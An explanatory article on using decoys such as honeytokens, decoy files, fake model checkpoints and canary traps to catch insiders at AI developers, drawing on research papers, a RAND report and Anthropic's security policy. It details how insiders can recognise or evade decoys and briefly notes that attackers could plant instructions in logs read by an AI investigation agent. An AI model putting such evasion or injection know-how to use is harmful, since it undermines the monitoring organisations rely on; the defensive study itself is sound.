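# Using Decoys to Detect Insiders in Research Organizations with Broad Data Access

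## What are decoys, and why is broad access a problem for them?

In computer security, a decoy is a fake asset that an organization plants among its real ones so that contact with it raises an alert. It can be a file, a password, a database record or a whole server. Security teams use decoys mainly to detect outside attackers, according to *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats. Teams can also use them against insiders, meaning employees, contractors and anyone else with authorized access.

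Companies that build AI are particularly interested in detecting insiders because one employee may be able to read trained models, training code and research notes that a competitor or foreign government would pay a great deal for. The trouble is that hundreds of honest colleagues also read them every day.

Four terms cover most of the field:

- A honeytoken is a decoy in the form of data, such as a credit card number that belongs to nobody and sits in a customer database.
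- A decoy document, or honeyfile, is a fake file that looks worth opening or stealing, such as a memo titled "acquisition targets" in a shared folder. Some carry a beacon, which is code or a link that reports back when someone opens the file.
- A honeypot is a whole fake system with no real use, such as a finance server that holds no real accounts.
- A canary trap gives each recipient a slightly different version of the same document, say with a different budget figure in each, so that a leaked copy identifies its source.

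### Spitzner's proposal

People used decoy information before it was called a "honeytoken". Map makers put invented towns on their maps to catch copyists, and the astronomer Cliff Stoll planted fake files to track a German hacker. The word "honeytoken" appeared on a security mailing list on February 21, 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros asked why only machines and networks should serve as bait when accounts and documents could too. Spitzner (2003), the founder of a honeypot research group called the Honeynet Project, replied the same day with the example of a document titled "research and development", which could contain anything and would carry a unique tracking number that network sensors could detect.

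In July 2003, Lance Spitzner developed the idea in an article for the security company Symantec. He saw honeytokens as primarily a tool against insiders, because insiders know the environment and can reach files that outsiders never see. His invited conference essay *Honeypots*, from the same year, described insiders as seeking an organization's information rather than its systems, which is a reason to use information as bait. According to *Honeyquest* (2024), a paper on how enticing different decoys look to attackers, Spitzner was among the first to use honeypots against insiders.

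His best-known example is a hospital that adds a medical record for a nonexistent patient named "John F. Kennedy" to its database. An employee browsing for interesting records will notice the name, and if they open the record, the hospital has very probably found someone violating patient privacy.

### The premise, and a search for an old checkpoint

The scheme depends on nobody having a legitimate reason to touch the decoy. As Spitzner wrote in the Symantec article, "no honeytoken has any authorized use."

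If the premise holds, decoys save a security team a great deal of work. The usual alternative is behavioral monitoring, which means looking for unusual patterns in what people access. A hospital that tries this has to judge which of many permitted lookups, by hundreds of permitted users, were improper. It will get many of them wrong and produce false alarms, which are alerts that a person or software sets off with no intent to steal or leak. A decoy removes the need for this judgment because any contact with it is improper.

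The hospital example works because privacy law limits who may look at patient data, even if the database lets a nurse open any record. A nurse therefore has few good reasons to open a record, and treating the patient cannot be one of them if the patient does not exist.

In many research groups, staff also have many good reasons to open a file. They have broad access, meaning permission to read far more than their current task needs, and their employer wants them to use it. Suppose a researcher needs to reproduce a result from last spring. She needs the checkpoint behind it, which is a saved copy of the numbers the AI model learned in training (its weights), but the colleague who ran the experiment has left. She searches shared storage for part of the project's name and finds thirty folders with names like "final", "final_v2" and "do_not_delete". She opens the configuration files in a dozen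 of them, then runs a short script that reads the first part of every checkpoint to see which has the right number of layers. If one of the thirty folders is a decoy, she has now accessed it, perhaps twice.

The premise is still strictly true, since she had no use for that particular file. But she could not have known that before opening it, and she had good reason to open it because it looked like the one she needed. A thief looking for the best model to copy might have run the same search and script, and the alert would have looked the same.

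In most organizations, the share of staff who are malicious (the base rate) is presumably very low. If even a small fraction of honest staff run into decoys in a year, they could easily outnumber the malicious staff who do.

In the same article, Spitzner conceded that contact with a fake research plan might come from a "confused employee", and he advised using other tools to establish intent. Where access is broad, an employee could also open the plan innocently without being confused.

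The premise fails more for some decoys than for others. Another of Spitzner's examples is a fake email in a chief financial officer's mailbox that contains a login for a honeypot posing as a finance server. To set off the alert, someone has to read another person's mail and then log in with another person's password, and it is hard to think of a research task that would involve either. How much a security team can learn from a decoy therefore depends heavily on what it imitates and where it is placed.

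### Traitors and masqueraders

How well a decoy works also depends on who is looking. A traitor is an insider who misuses their own authorized access. A masquerader uses another person's account and therefore does not know its contents. Masqueraders can be outsiders with a stolen password, but *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020), a survey of ways to detect database misuse, also counts employees who take over a colleague's credentials. Such an employee will usually know more about the organization than an outsider and can better imitate how its staff behave.

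Decoys can still help a security team detect a masquerader, someone using another person's account. The team can put a file of fake passwords in a researcher's home folder and tell her about it, so she has no reason to open it again. A stranger in her account has to look around to find anything of value, so whoever opens the file is probably not her. Her broad access to other people's files hardly matters, because the decoy is in her own folder, which she knows well.

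Nothing like this works for a traitor. A traitor on the research staff may already know which training run produced the best model and where its checkpoints are, or can ask a colleague. They may therefore never search, and so never come across a decoy. If they do search, their activity looks like that of the researcher hunting for last spring's result. They may also know that decoys exist, because they helped set them up or because the employer has given general notice, which means telling staff that decoys are in use but not what or where they are.

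So a decoy that performs well against masqueraders may do little against traitors, and results for one group should not be treated as results for the other. The literature often uses "insider" for both. *Insight into Insiders and IT*, for instance, lists under insider threats a decoy-document sensor that Salem and Stolfo designed in 2011 to detect masqueraders copying data from Windows XP machines. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009), proposes a use of decoys that could in principle work against traitors too. The decoys are meant to confuse an attacker who is trying to steal information, so that telling real documents from bogus ones takes effort. That could help even if no alert is ever triggered. In a shared research folder, though, honest readers would have to make the same effort.

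For AI developers, the traitor is the harder case and arguably the more important one, because the people with the best access to a model do not need to masquerade to get at it.

### What AI developers have to protect

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, distinguishes between a developer's model weights and its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind its models. Someone who steals the weights can run the model at once, while someone who steals only the insights has no model to run but can use them to build better models for years, given enough computing power and talent. These insights are very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

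Weights are big files, and a developer can keep them in a few places. The second of the five security levels in RAND's earlier report on securing weights (2024) already included keeping them only on servers, never on laptops. Know-how is much harder to confine. The same training recipe may exist as code on several machines, in an internal document, in a chat thread and in the memories of a few dozen people. Experts whom RAND consulted warned that some of the most valuable ideas are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

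Decoys rely on the premise that no one has a legitimate reason to open them. This has a fair chance of holding for a fake set of weights on a server where few people need to handle raw files. It is less likely to hold for a fake design document, which has to sit among real ones in folders that people browse as part of their work. No decoy will catch someone who reads only the genuine document their job requires and leaves with an idea from it memorized.

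Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights about how to train models often require broad access within research teams, because people have to implement an idea and revise it repeatedly. They give the example of Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses training data at a hypothetical company. She needs to know how another team's new money-saving training recipe depends on the data it gets. In the scenario that RAND heads "Current Best Practice", the company has good ordinary security (single sign-on, encryption, logging), but Dr. Chen can open the other team's repository and read the whole recipe, as could any logged-in employee.

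A fake recipe in that repository could well have caught Dr. Chen, who was doing her job.

RAND's main remedy is to divide information into compartments, each open only to the people who need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the same request would be handled under progressively stricter rules. At their second level, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary. At the third, the compartments have codewords and their own nondisclosure agreements, someone with clearance prepares a sanitized summary, and the system flags the transfer because it is the first between those two groups. The fourth level requires approval from two people and a separate encryption key for each compartment. At the fifth, she does not know who works on the recipe, and the answer reaches her on physical media under a two-person rule.

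Each step limits what one traitor can take but also makes it slower to get answers to legitimate questions. According to the report, constraints on daily work become noticeable at the third level, which is also the level meant to stop insider threats, and the top two levels are likely to reshape how an organization operates. Keeping people inside a single compartment is especially awkward in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Most of the experts RAND consulted accepted both the need for strong security and its drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the security was worth the drawbacks.

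Compartments also partly restore the premise behind decoys. Once Dr. Chen has no business in the recipe team's files, it is suspicious if she opens a fake file there. But the access controls should have stopped her and logged the attempt before she reached it. The people who can still reach the fake are mostly members of the recipe team, who have ordinary reasons to open files there and a good idea of which recipes are real.

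Canary traps avoid this difficulty because everyone may read their own marked copy, and the alarm comes only when one turns up somewhere it should not be. RAND places them at the fourth level and suggests making them from slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents. However, they work only after a leak, and only if the leaked version surfaces with its alterations intact, so an insider who explains the idea in their own words may leave nothing to trace.

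### What developers have said about insiders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has changed its public statements about which insiders its security measures cover. On October 15, 2024, it published a non-binding list of planned safeguards, which remains on the history page of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The list included compartments, an insider threat program, research tools that give no direct access to model weights, and honeypots, "including fake model weights", for detecting unauthorized access to systems. Anthropic wrote that many of these measures were already in place but did not specify which. The term "unauthorized access" covers intruders and employees who exceed their permissions, but not a traitor who stays within theirs.

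On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it requires once a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous capability. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with anyone compromised by a state. It counted insiders as sophisticated if they had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore still covered employees without such access but excluded the people who could most easily steal weights.

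Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, is more ambitious about insiders, at least for AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic plans to monitor behavior on a very large scale by collecting logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for security threats, including concerning behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, and it would extend the necessary controls to a company's most privileged engineers and its chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation on its own, and because it covers only catastrophic harm, an employee who sells a training recipe to a rival might fall outside it.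 The policy does treat a malicious insider with full access as a serious threat, and such a person is also among the most likely to know where the decoys are.

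## How does a decoy among weights, code or data work?

Much of the published detail on building decoys comes from a group of computer scientists at Columbia University. In 2009 they described the Decoy Document Distributor, or D3, a website that makes decoy documents on request. *Bait and Snitch*, by Voris, Jermyn and colleagues, explains how it works. A user picks a type of document, such as a tax form, and D3 fills in a template from a database of fake identities. D3 also adds a beacon to the file, so that the user gets an email if anyone opens it.

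An AI developer would want decoys that look like checkpoints and training code rather than tax forms, but the steps are the same. Its security team has to make the decoy plausible, put it where a thief will come across it, record any contact with it and alert someone who can act.

### What makes a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues, who designed D3, list seven properties of a good decoy and define most of them as probabilities:

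- A believable decoy is hard to tell from a real document. The test is to show a thief one decoy and one real document and ask which is real. The decoy is perfect if the thief is right only half the time.
- An enticing decoy attracts the thief as strongly as the documents they came for, so they are equally likely to choose either.
- A conspicuous decoy takes few steps to find. A file on the desktop takes none, and a file that turns up in the first search takes one.
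- A detectable decoy raises an alert when someone touches it, ideally every time.
- Variable decoys share no feature that gives them away. A thief who has identified all the earlier ones still has to guess about the next.
- A non-interfering decoy leaves honest users exactly as likely to reach the documents they need as they were before.
- A differentiable decoy is obvious to legitimate users. In the test for believability, they would pick the real document every time.

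Voris and colleagues add that the alert should be too subtle for the thief to notice. They also treat decoys as effective for only a limited time, because thieves tend to want recent material.

On a personal laptop, all of these can hold at once, because the owner can easily recognize a fake that looks real to a masquerader.

In a shared research folder, a decoy cannot fully meet two of the definitions at once, because an honest researcher and a traitor on the same team know the same things about the files. If the traitor has to guess which file is real, so does the researcher, however well the decoy is made. The security team could tell trusted staff which files are fake, but any of them might be the traitor. A developer that wants to catch traitors in shared folders therefore has to give up some differentiability and accept more false alarms. How well insiders recognize fakes in practice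 has to be tested by experiment.

### Making the fake

An interesting file name may matter more to a decoy's success than convincing text. Bowen and colleagues point out that a thief may have to open a document to judge whether it is real, and opening it sets off the alert.

Fake credentials are the easiest decoys to make, since a cloud access key is a string in a fixed format. They tend to be recognizable as fakes from their context. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) built a generator that takes names from the organization's own systems. For example, a key at a payments company called Payflow might belong to an account named "payflow_payments_api_deploy" rather than "admin". Weinberg compared 32 of these fakes with 32 made from generic templates. Both sets scored about equally well on format (0.88 and 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1), but PHANTOM's fakes fitted the organization much better (0.71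 against 0.40).

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the scoring program gave points for the organization's own terms, which PHANTOM had inserted. Weinberg also reports a "human acceptance" rate of 100% for PHANTOM and 6% for the templates, but a formula produced those figures and no person judged the fakes.

Fake database rows are hard to make convincing because real rows follow many unwritten rules. For example, a customer's postcode matches their city, and their first order comes after they signed up. HoneyGen, a system that *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control* (2023) describes briefly, extracts such rules from the real data and generates rows that follow them. These rows suit a customer table, where staff look up one record at a time, but not training data, because every training job reads every row and the model would learn from the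 fakes.

Decoy code has to compile, run and look like the company's other code. Voris and colleagues describe decoy Java programs with beacons that go off when someone compiles or runs them. One way to make such programs is to transform real code until it is no longer worth stealing.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a tool that adds fake security flaws to a real repository to waste the time of AI agents that hunt for bugs. It rewrites each flaw with the repository's own data types and naming conventions. It also builds each one from a different template, so that finding one does not expose the rest. The same rewriting could help a decoy function blend in, but most software teams automatically compile the whole repository after every change, which would set off a beacon that responds to compiling each time. Decoy code with that kind of beacon is better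 off in a repository of its own.

A developer can also fake a whole server. *InferD* (2026) describes a honeypot that imitates the servers on which companies run AI models. It contains no model, because a real one would cost money to run, its response times would vary in ways an attacker can measure, and the attacker could use it.

A canary trap uses small differences between copies of a real document, so it doesn't need a fake one. If a memo has ten places where either of two wordings would do, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, enough to give each member of a research staff of 1,000 a different one. But two colleagues who compare copies will notice the differences. In a training recipe, the differences would have to be in the settings, so colleagues who think they are running the same experiment would be running different ones. Fake technical documents can also mislead the people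 who work from them.

### Placing it

The Columbia group automated this step too. Voris and colleagues describe a tool that scans a computer for the ten folders with the most recently opened documents and the ten with the most documents. It starts with folders on both lists and spreads the decoys among them.

The tool may name a decoy by adding "-final" or "-updated" to an existing file name. It then dates the decoy up to two days after the newest file in the folder, so that the decoy comes first when a thief sorts by date. Alternatively, the tool adds a date to an existing name, or separates words with underscores or hyphens to match other names in the folder.

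These rules make sense for a laptop whose owner knows which files are real. In a shared store, following them would put decoys where honest people look most, because a researcher who wants last spring's result is also drawn to the busiest folder and the newest file with "final" in its name.

A research organization would do better to put decoys where a thief has reason to look and a colleague does not. Two such places are the finance chief's mailbox in Spitzner's example and a backup of a departed manager's home folder. There are fewer such places for decoy checkpoints than for decoy passwords, because researchers routinely read each other's checkpoints as part of their work.

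### Recording contact

A beacon is the simplest sensor. In a Word document, D3 hides a link to an image on a remote server, and Word requests the image when someone opens the file. In a PDF, D3 uses a short JavaScript program. Either way, the request carries a code unique to that decoy, so the server can record which file someone opened and the network address the request came from.

Bowen and colleagues tested this by sending beacon documents to internet users. The PDF beacons worked in all eleven tests with Adobe's reader and in neither of the two with other readers. The Word beacons failed in Google Docs and OpenOffice. Engineers who read files with command-line tools on Linux, as many AI researchers do, would probably set off few of them. A careful thief can also disconnect from the network before opening the files.

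A sensor on the computer avoids both problems. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues describe one in *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat* that recognizes decoys by a hidden keyed code. D3 computes the code from words in the document and a secret key, then stores it in a part of the PDF that does not affect how the page looks. Anyone with the key can recompute the code and check that it matches. To anyone else, the code looks like a random string. D3 also puts random strings in the same place in every ordinary PDF, so a thief who inspects the files cannot tell which are decoys.

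Whenever a program loads a file, the sensor repeats the calculation and raises an alert if the code matches. In a test on a Windows XP machine with 108 decoys and 2,000 ordinary PDFs, it raised an alert every time a program loaded a decoy. Copying or compressing 50 files took 1.3 seconds longer on average with the sensor running. But routine antivirus scans also load files, so they set off false alarms.

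The sensor need not be secret. *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2009) assumes that attackers know about the monitoring but do not have the key or know which files are decoys. The scheme does not protect against an administrator who holds the key, and the paper leaves the problem of malicious administrators open. The scheme could in principle be used for checkpoints, which often have a header with room for free text, but the developer would then also have to add random strings to all its real checkpoints.

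Fake credentials need no sensor inside the organization, because defenders can watch the account they open from anywhere. For its fake Gmail logins, D3 runs a script that signs in to each account and reads the network addresses of the last five visits. The script triggers an alert if it finds any address other than its own, or if its login fails, which suggests that a thief has changed the password.

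Large files usually sit in a cloud or cluster storage service that logs every request, so the log can show when someone touches a decoy. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, set up a decoy storage area on Amazon's cloud and connected its log to an AI agent that investigates any contact. The log is hard to use directly because one person who fetches three files produces a string of separate requests to list, check and read, which may be recorded under a temporary credential rather than the person's own identity. The system therefore groups requests by identity, credential, network address and resource, and the agent writes a report on each group.

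Manivannan and Alharthi staged ten scenarios, including listing, reading and deleting files. The agent fully reconstructed nine of them, and its reports took four to five minutes. The researchers did not compare the agent with any other method. They also note that thieves can choose some of the text that ends up in the log, such as file names, and could use it to give the agent instructions. The prototype does not yet address this weakness.

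### Which contact is hardest to explain

All these sensors can alert a security team to contact with a decoy, but some kinds of contact are much more suspicious than others. The table lists them from the easiest to explain innocently to the hardest.

| What happened to the decoy | What can record it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone listed it | Storage log | They opened the folder it is in |
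| Someone opened it | Beacon, host sensor, storage log | They were looking for another file, or antivirus software was scanning |
| Someone copied it in bulk with other files | Host sensor, storage log | They were backing up a project or moving it to another machine |
| Someone moved it outside the organization | Network monitor, canary trap | They were sharing a folder with a contractor, or syncing it to a cloud service |
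| Someone used it | Login monitor, beacon in code | They ran an old script with a fake key in it, or a security scanner was testing keys |

The order is only approximate. Copying a whole project at midnight during a notice period looks worse than syncing one folder to an approved service.

The more suspicious events also tend to come later. When a thief opens a decoy, the security team may still have time to stop them from taking anything. By the time someone uses a stolen key, the thief has probably taken the real files next to it too. D3's documents contain markers that a network monitor can search for, so it might catch the files on their way out unless the thief encrypts them.

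A canary trap can use fake secrets instead of altered wording, as the industrial security company Dragos did in a large experiment from July to November 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt contained its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. The bait existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*), so the team could wait for someone to use a key and then know which prompt that person had read.

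The team found attackers inside three companies that run AI models for customers. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. At the largest, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tried some within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The stolen bait appeared in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. Constantin reported that resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used planted secrets. Some of those leaks required no break-in.

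Dragos tested outside providers, not employees. A stranger has no good reason to try a key from someone else's prompt, but a researcher may well run a colleague's script without noticing that it contains a key. The experiment also could only catch thieves who wanted cloud accounts. Anyone who read the prompts without using the bait went unnoticed, and a traitor who wants a training recipe would have little use for an Amazon key.

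### The chance of meeting a decoy

If a security team responds when someone opens a decoy, rather than waiting for someone to use it, its chance of catching a thief depends on how many files the thief reads and how they choose them. The simplest case is a thief who reads at random.

Suppose a store holds N files, of which d are decoys, and someone reads k of them. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k files out of N, and C(N − d, k) of those contain no decoy. The chance of meeting at least one decoy is therefore:

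1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k)

If a store of 10,000 files contains 50 decoys, someone who reads 10 files has about a 5% chance of opening a decoy. The chance rises to 39.6% at 100 files, passes 50% at 138, and reaches 92.4% at 500. A few decoys are therefore enough to catch a thief who copies everything, but one who takes only a handful of files will probably go undetected.

Real thieves do not choose at random. A traitor who already knows where the best checkpoint is has zero chance of picking a decoy, however many there are. A thief who searches for the best model might be more likely to pick a decoy than the formula predicts, if the decoys are enticing enough.

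The formula does not depend on motive. An honest researcher who runs a script over 500 random files also has a 92.4% chance of setting off an alert. If twenty honest researchers each read 100 random files, about eight of them will open a decoy. Doubling the number of decoys to 100 raises the chance from 39.6% to about 64% for anyone who reads 100 random files, whether a thief or an honest researcher. To tell thieves from honest researchers, the security team has to rely on where it puts the decoys or on what people do with them afterward.

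### A decoy checkpoint, from creation to alert

Suppose an AI developer wants to put a decoy in the store where its researchers keep checkpoints. Published work is of limited help. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews honeypot defenses for models, but they deal with extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries in order to imitate it, rather than with the theft of checkpoint files. The following example is invented, but its numbers are typical of how developers train and store models.

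The security team is faking a model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume also contains a more precise copy of the weights and some running averages. These commonly add 12 bytes per parameter, for a total of 980 gigabytes. Anyone who lists the folder will see the file sizes, so the decoy's files need to be as big as a real model's would be.

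A decoy weights file also needs a header that lists the right number of layers and the right dimensions for each, because a researcher's or thief's script will read the header first. The team can fill the rest of the file with random numbers. The resulting model produces gibberish, but nobody can find that out without opening the file.

A fake weights file is easier to make than the training history that should accompany it. A real training run leaves behind a configuration file, evaluation scores, earlier checkpoints, a log of how the model's error fell over time and a record of the chips used. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. On 1,024 chips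 that each perform 400 trillion operations per second, the run takes about 17 days. If a decoy's records claim that this run took place in March when it didn't, researchers who compete for those chips would know that nobody had 1,024 of them for that long.

So the team instead presents the decoy as a slightly retrained version of an existing model, saved for deployment. Such retraining might have taken a few chips one afternoon, so the decoy needs only the 140 gigabytes of weights, a configuration file, a short training log and a page of test scores. Their dates should agree. The owner should be a real account, since colleagues can look it up, and the permissions should match those of neighboring files.

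The team puts the decoy in a folder of models awaiting release, which few researchers have a reason to open. The decoy's configuration file contains a fake key to an empty cloud account. Checkpoints in the safer modern formats contain only data and cannot run a beacon, so the team's best chance of detecting a thief who has already left with the files is that the thief tries the key.

Some software, such as backup and indexing jobs, reads every file, including the decoy. The team could tell these jobs to skip the decoy, but any engineer who maintains the jobs could then find the decoys by reading the list of files to skip. Letting the jobs read the decoy and ignoring alerts from their accounts is safer, but an engineer who can run commands from the backup account can then open the decoy unnoticed.

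Next, the team sets the rules for alerts. The storage service logs listing and reading separately, and the team ignores listing. Reading a few kilobytes of the header creates a note. Reading all 140 gigabytes sends an alert to two people in security, and any use of the key triggers an immediate call to them.

A researcher searching for last spring's checkpoint might run a script that reads only the header of each checkpoint file, including the decoy's. The log would show one small read of the decoy among dozens of similar reads in other folders. It would show a full read if a thief copied the whole release folder, but also if a researcher mistook the decoy for the model she needed and loaded it to run a test.

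The alert may also arrive too late to stop a theft. Copying 140 gigabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes just under two minutes. If the alert takes four to five minutes, as the reports did in Manivannan and Alharthi's tests, a thief could already have copied a real model of the same size from the same folder. The two people in security would still learn which account read the files, from what address, and what else it read in the same session.

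## Can insiders recognize a decoy?

The decoy checkpoint will catch a traitor only if the traitor believes it is a real model. In studies that asked people to tell decoys from real items, most participants did little better than guessing. But nearly all of them were judging material they had never seen before, while a traitor on a research team may have worked with the real files for years.

### Judging an item by its looks

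In Bowen and colleagues' believability test, the thief has to tell the decoy from the real document using only the information in the two documents. The thief can't look up a name in the staff directory or rely on remembering that nobody on the team ever worked on such a project. A decoy could therefore pass the test perfectly and still fool nobody in the office where it is kept.

Bowen and colleagues proposed the test in 2009 but did not run it on their documents. Instead, they put decoys on bait machines among the files of three invented users, posted logins on web forums and tracked who visited. Of the 20 people who visited in the first week, five set off an alert by using a login from a decoy, so the decoys convinced at least some strangers. Bowen and colleagues admitted that they did not yet have a good way to evaluate the system on traitors.

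*Design and Analysis of Decoy Systems for Computer Security* (Bowen, 2011) describes a test of whether human judges could tell real network traffic from fake. Users of five computers on a private network emailed each other, browsed the web and transferred files for about 15 minutes. Software then made an altered copy of each computer's traffic, added fake logins and mixed the copies with the originals. The judges could use any tool to decide which of the resulting ten computers were real.

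Fifteen judges, mostly researchers and graduate students in network security, had experience with network traffic. Bowen asked them to spend at least 15 minutes on the task. Another 19 were students in a network security class who did the task as graded homework and, going by the length of their answers, worked considerably longer. The experienced judges were right 49% of the time and the students 55%. Neither score differs significantly from the 50% that guessing would give.

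The test was small, though. The students made 190 judgments, so a score of 55% is compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 62%, and even that range is too narrow because they all judged the same ten computers. Four of the 34 judges got seven out of ten right, which is about as many as guessing alone would produce, and Bowen found that their reasons were mistaken.

Four of the students did find real flaws in the fake traffic. One was a poor design choice and the other a bug, and Bowen's group fixed both. An organization worried about a traitor should care more about those four students than about the average. Someone who finds a fault common to all the decoys can avoid every one. When each decoy has its own faults, it does little harm if people spot some of them because, as Bowen points out, a thief has to fall for only one.

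Some of the judges were insiders of a sort. Several knew the layout of the department's network and one worked for its computing facility, but Bowen reports that this did not help them. It is hard to see how it could have, because the people who generated the real traffic used test identities created for the experiment. Even a judge who knew everyone in the department would not have recognized anyone in the real or decoy traffic.

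Studies of fake database records have had similar results. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (Shabtai and colleagues, 2016) found that users had difficulty telling automatically generated records from real ones, then tested whether a warning changed people's behavior. HoneyGen, an earlier generator by Bercovitch, Renford, Shabtai and colleagues, creates fake records from rules it extracts from a real database. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (Reti, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a study of decoys written by language models, reports that human observers could not tell HoneyGen's records from genuine ones.

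These results probably carry over to insiders for some kinds of data. Nobody at a bank with two million customers knows them all, so a clerk has to judge a fake customer record by how it looks, much as an outsider would. By contrast, an AI developer may have hundreds of thousands of checkpoints, but the ones most worth stealing come from a few large training runs, and much of the research staff could probably name those runs.

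### What a colleague knows

A colleague can often recognize a decoy without studying the file closely, because they know which projects exist. They may also know who made the file or whether anyone uses it, since people talk about the models they work with. If they don't know, they can ask someone who does.

The invented decoy checkpoint was supposed to be a slightly retrained version of an existing model. If eight people at the company retrain models for release, they can quickly find out that none of them made it. A researcher on another team can't tell from the file that it is a decoy, but can casually ask one of the eight.

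Bowen and colleagues sort attackers into four levels of sophistication. Attackers at the lowest level have only a first glance to judge by, and those at the second can check details against an outside source, such as a telephone directory. Attackers at the third level have resources such as supercomputers or access to "other informed people who have organizational information". Almost any researcher with a friend on another team has that kind of access and so fits the third level.

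Bowen and colleagues suggest that only a perfect decoy might fool someone at the third level. Their example is the PDF with a hidden keyed code. The mathematics is sound, but it protects only the code. If the PDF is an expense report for a conference that the whole team knows never took place, anyone on the team can recognize the decoy without examining the code.

A traitor takes a risk by asking colleagues about a file, because one of them may remember the question after a theft. But researchers routinely ask each other about old files, so few would find the question memorable.

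### Decoys written to fit one organization

Language models can write a decoy in a company's own style and fill it with the names of real projects, so they might seem to solve this problem. Reti and colleagues had several models write seven kinds of decoy material, including log files, invoices, configuration files and databases. They tested 210 prompts on two of the seven kinds.

Reti and colleagues tested two kinds of decoy written by language models. The first was the honeyword, a fake password stored beside a user's real one so that a thief who steals the list does not know which to try. A program designed to pick out the real password succeeded 15.15% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the fakes and 29.29% of the time when an older method had generated them. The second was a file that tells search engines which parts of a website to skip. The researchers compared the models'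 versions with those of 846 popular websites and had experts rate them.

Both tests measure how typical a decoy looks, which is what matters for fooling an outsider. They don't show whether an employee would believe the decoy belonged to their own company. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model with access to a company's documents could presumably write much better decoys.

PHANTOM, the generator of fake credentials described earlier, is designed to tailor its fakes to one organization, using fixed rules rather than a language model. Weinberg gave it profiles of four sample companies, listing details such as their services, databases, teams and cloud regions, and it produced eight kinds of credential for each company. Weinberg estimates that three simulated scanners would flag 13% of these as suspicious, compared with 39% of the fakes made from generic templates. One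 of the three scanners is less likely to flag fakes that contain the company's own terms, and the scoring program also rates such fakes higher.

PHANTOM's "human acceptance" rate came from a formula, so no insiders took part. The formula is also circular because it counts the fakes whose overall believability score reaches 0.65, and human acceptance makes up 30% of that score. The published figures are inconsistent too. With Weinberg's weights, the four component scores total 0.83 for PHANTOM and 0.43 for the templates, but the paper reports 0.78 and 0.58. Weinberg suggests a larger study with real security professionals. That would be an improvement, but security professionals from elsewhere would still not know the company's accounts as well as its own engineers do.

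A language model could also try to write the missing background, including the design document, the chat messages that discuss it and review comments from three colleagues. But the messages would have to appear in channels that real people read, under the names of people who would know they hadn't written them. If the security team invented the colleagues instead, other staff would wonder who they were.

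A decoy that fooled even a well-informed traitor would also fool honest researchers, and some of them would try to use it.

### Fooling a thief but not a colleague

Voris and colleagues call the balance between fooling thieves and sparing legitimate users one of the most critical parts of deploying decoys. This balance is hard to strike on a research team because a traitor and an honest colleague know the same things about the files.

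If a traitor and an honest researcher recognized the same decoys, both would set off fewer alerts and neither would gain an advantage. But the traitor may recognize more of them, because a traitor has more reason to be suspicious of files than an honest researcher in a hurry. Suppose that in the earlier store of 10,000 files with 50 decoys, a wary traitor recognizes and avoids 40 decoys and an honest researcher only 25. If each reads 100 of the remaining files at random, the traitor has about a 10% chance of opening a decoy and the researcher about 22%, so the honest person is more than twice as likely to set off an alert.

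*Lost in Translation*, by Voris, Boggs and Stolfo, proposes machine-translating decoys into a language that nobody uses at work, while leaving tempting names, such as those of companies, in English. Legitimate users would see at once that the file was fake. A thief would have to take it away to translate it, which is a clearer sign of theft than opening it. The researchers tried this on excerpts from five web articles. A professor of Hebrew rated the intelligibility of the Hebrew versions at 4 or 5 out of 10, but the researchers did not test the decoys on users or mock thieves.

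This could work against a masquerader who does not know which languages the account's owner reads. A traitor would learn to skip the foreign files as quickly as other staff do. Voris, Boggs and Stolfo describe careful traitors as extremely difficult to deal with by technology alone. The scheme has further problems at an AI developer, because the staff read many languages and anyone can get a translation at their desk.

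Another option is to give each team its own decoys. Only the team's members would know which files in their folders were fake, perhaps because they had requested the decoys themselves. At a developer with 1,000 researchers in 40 teams of 25, each decoy could then catch any of the other 975 researchers without bothering the 25 who use the folder most.

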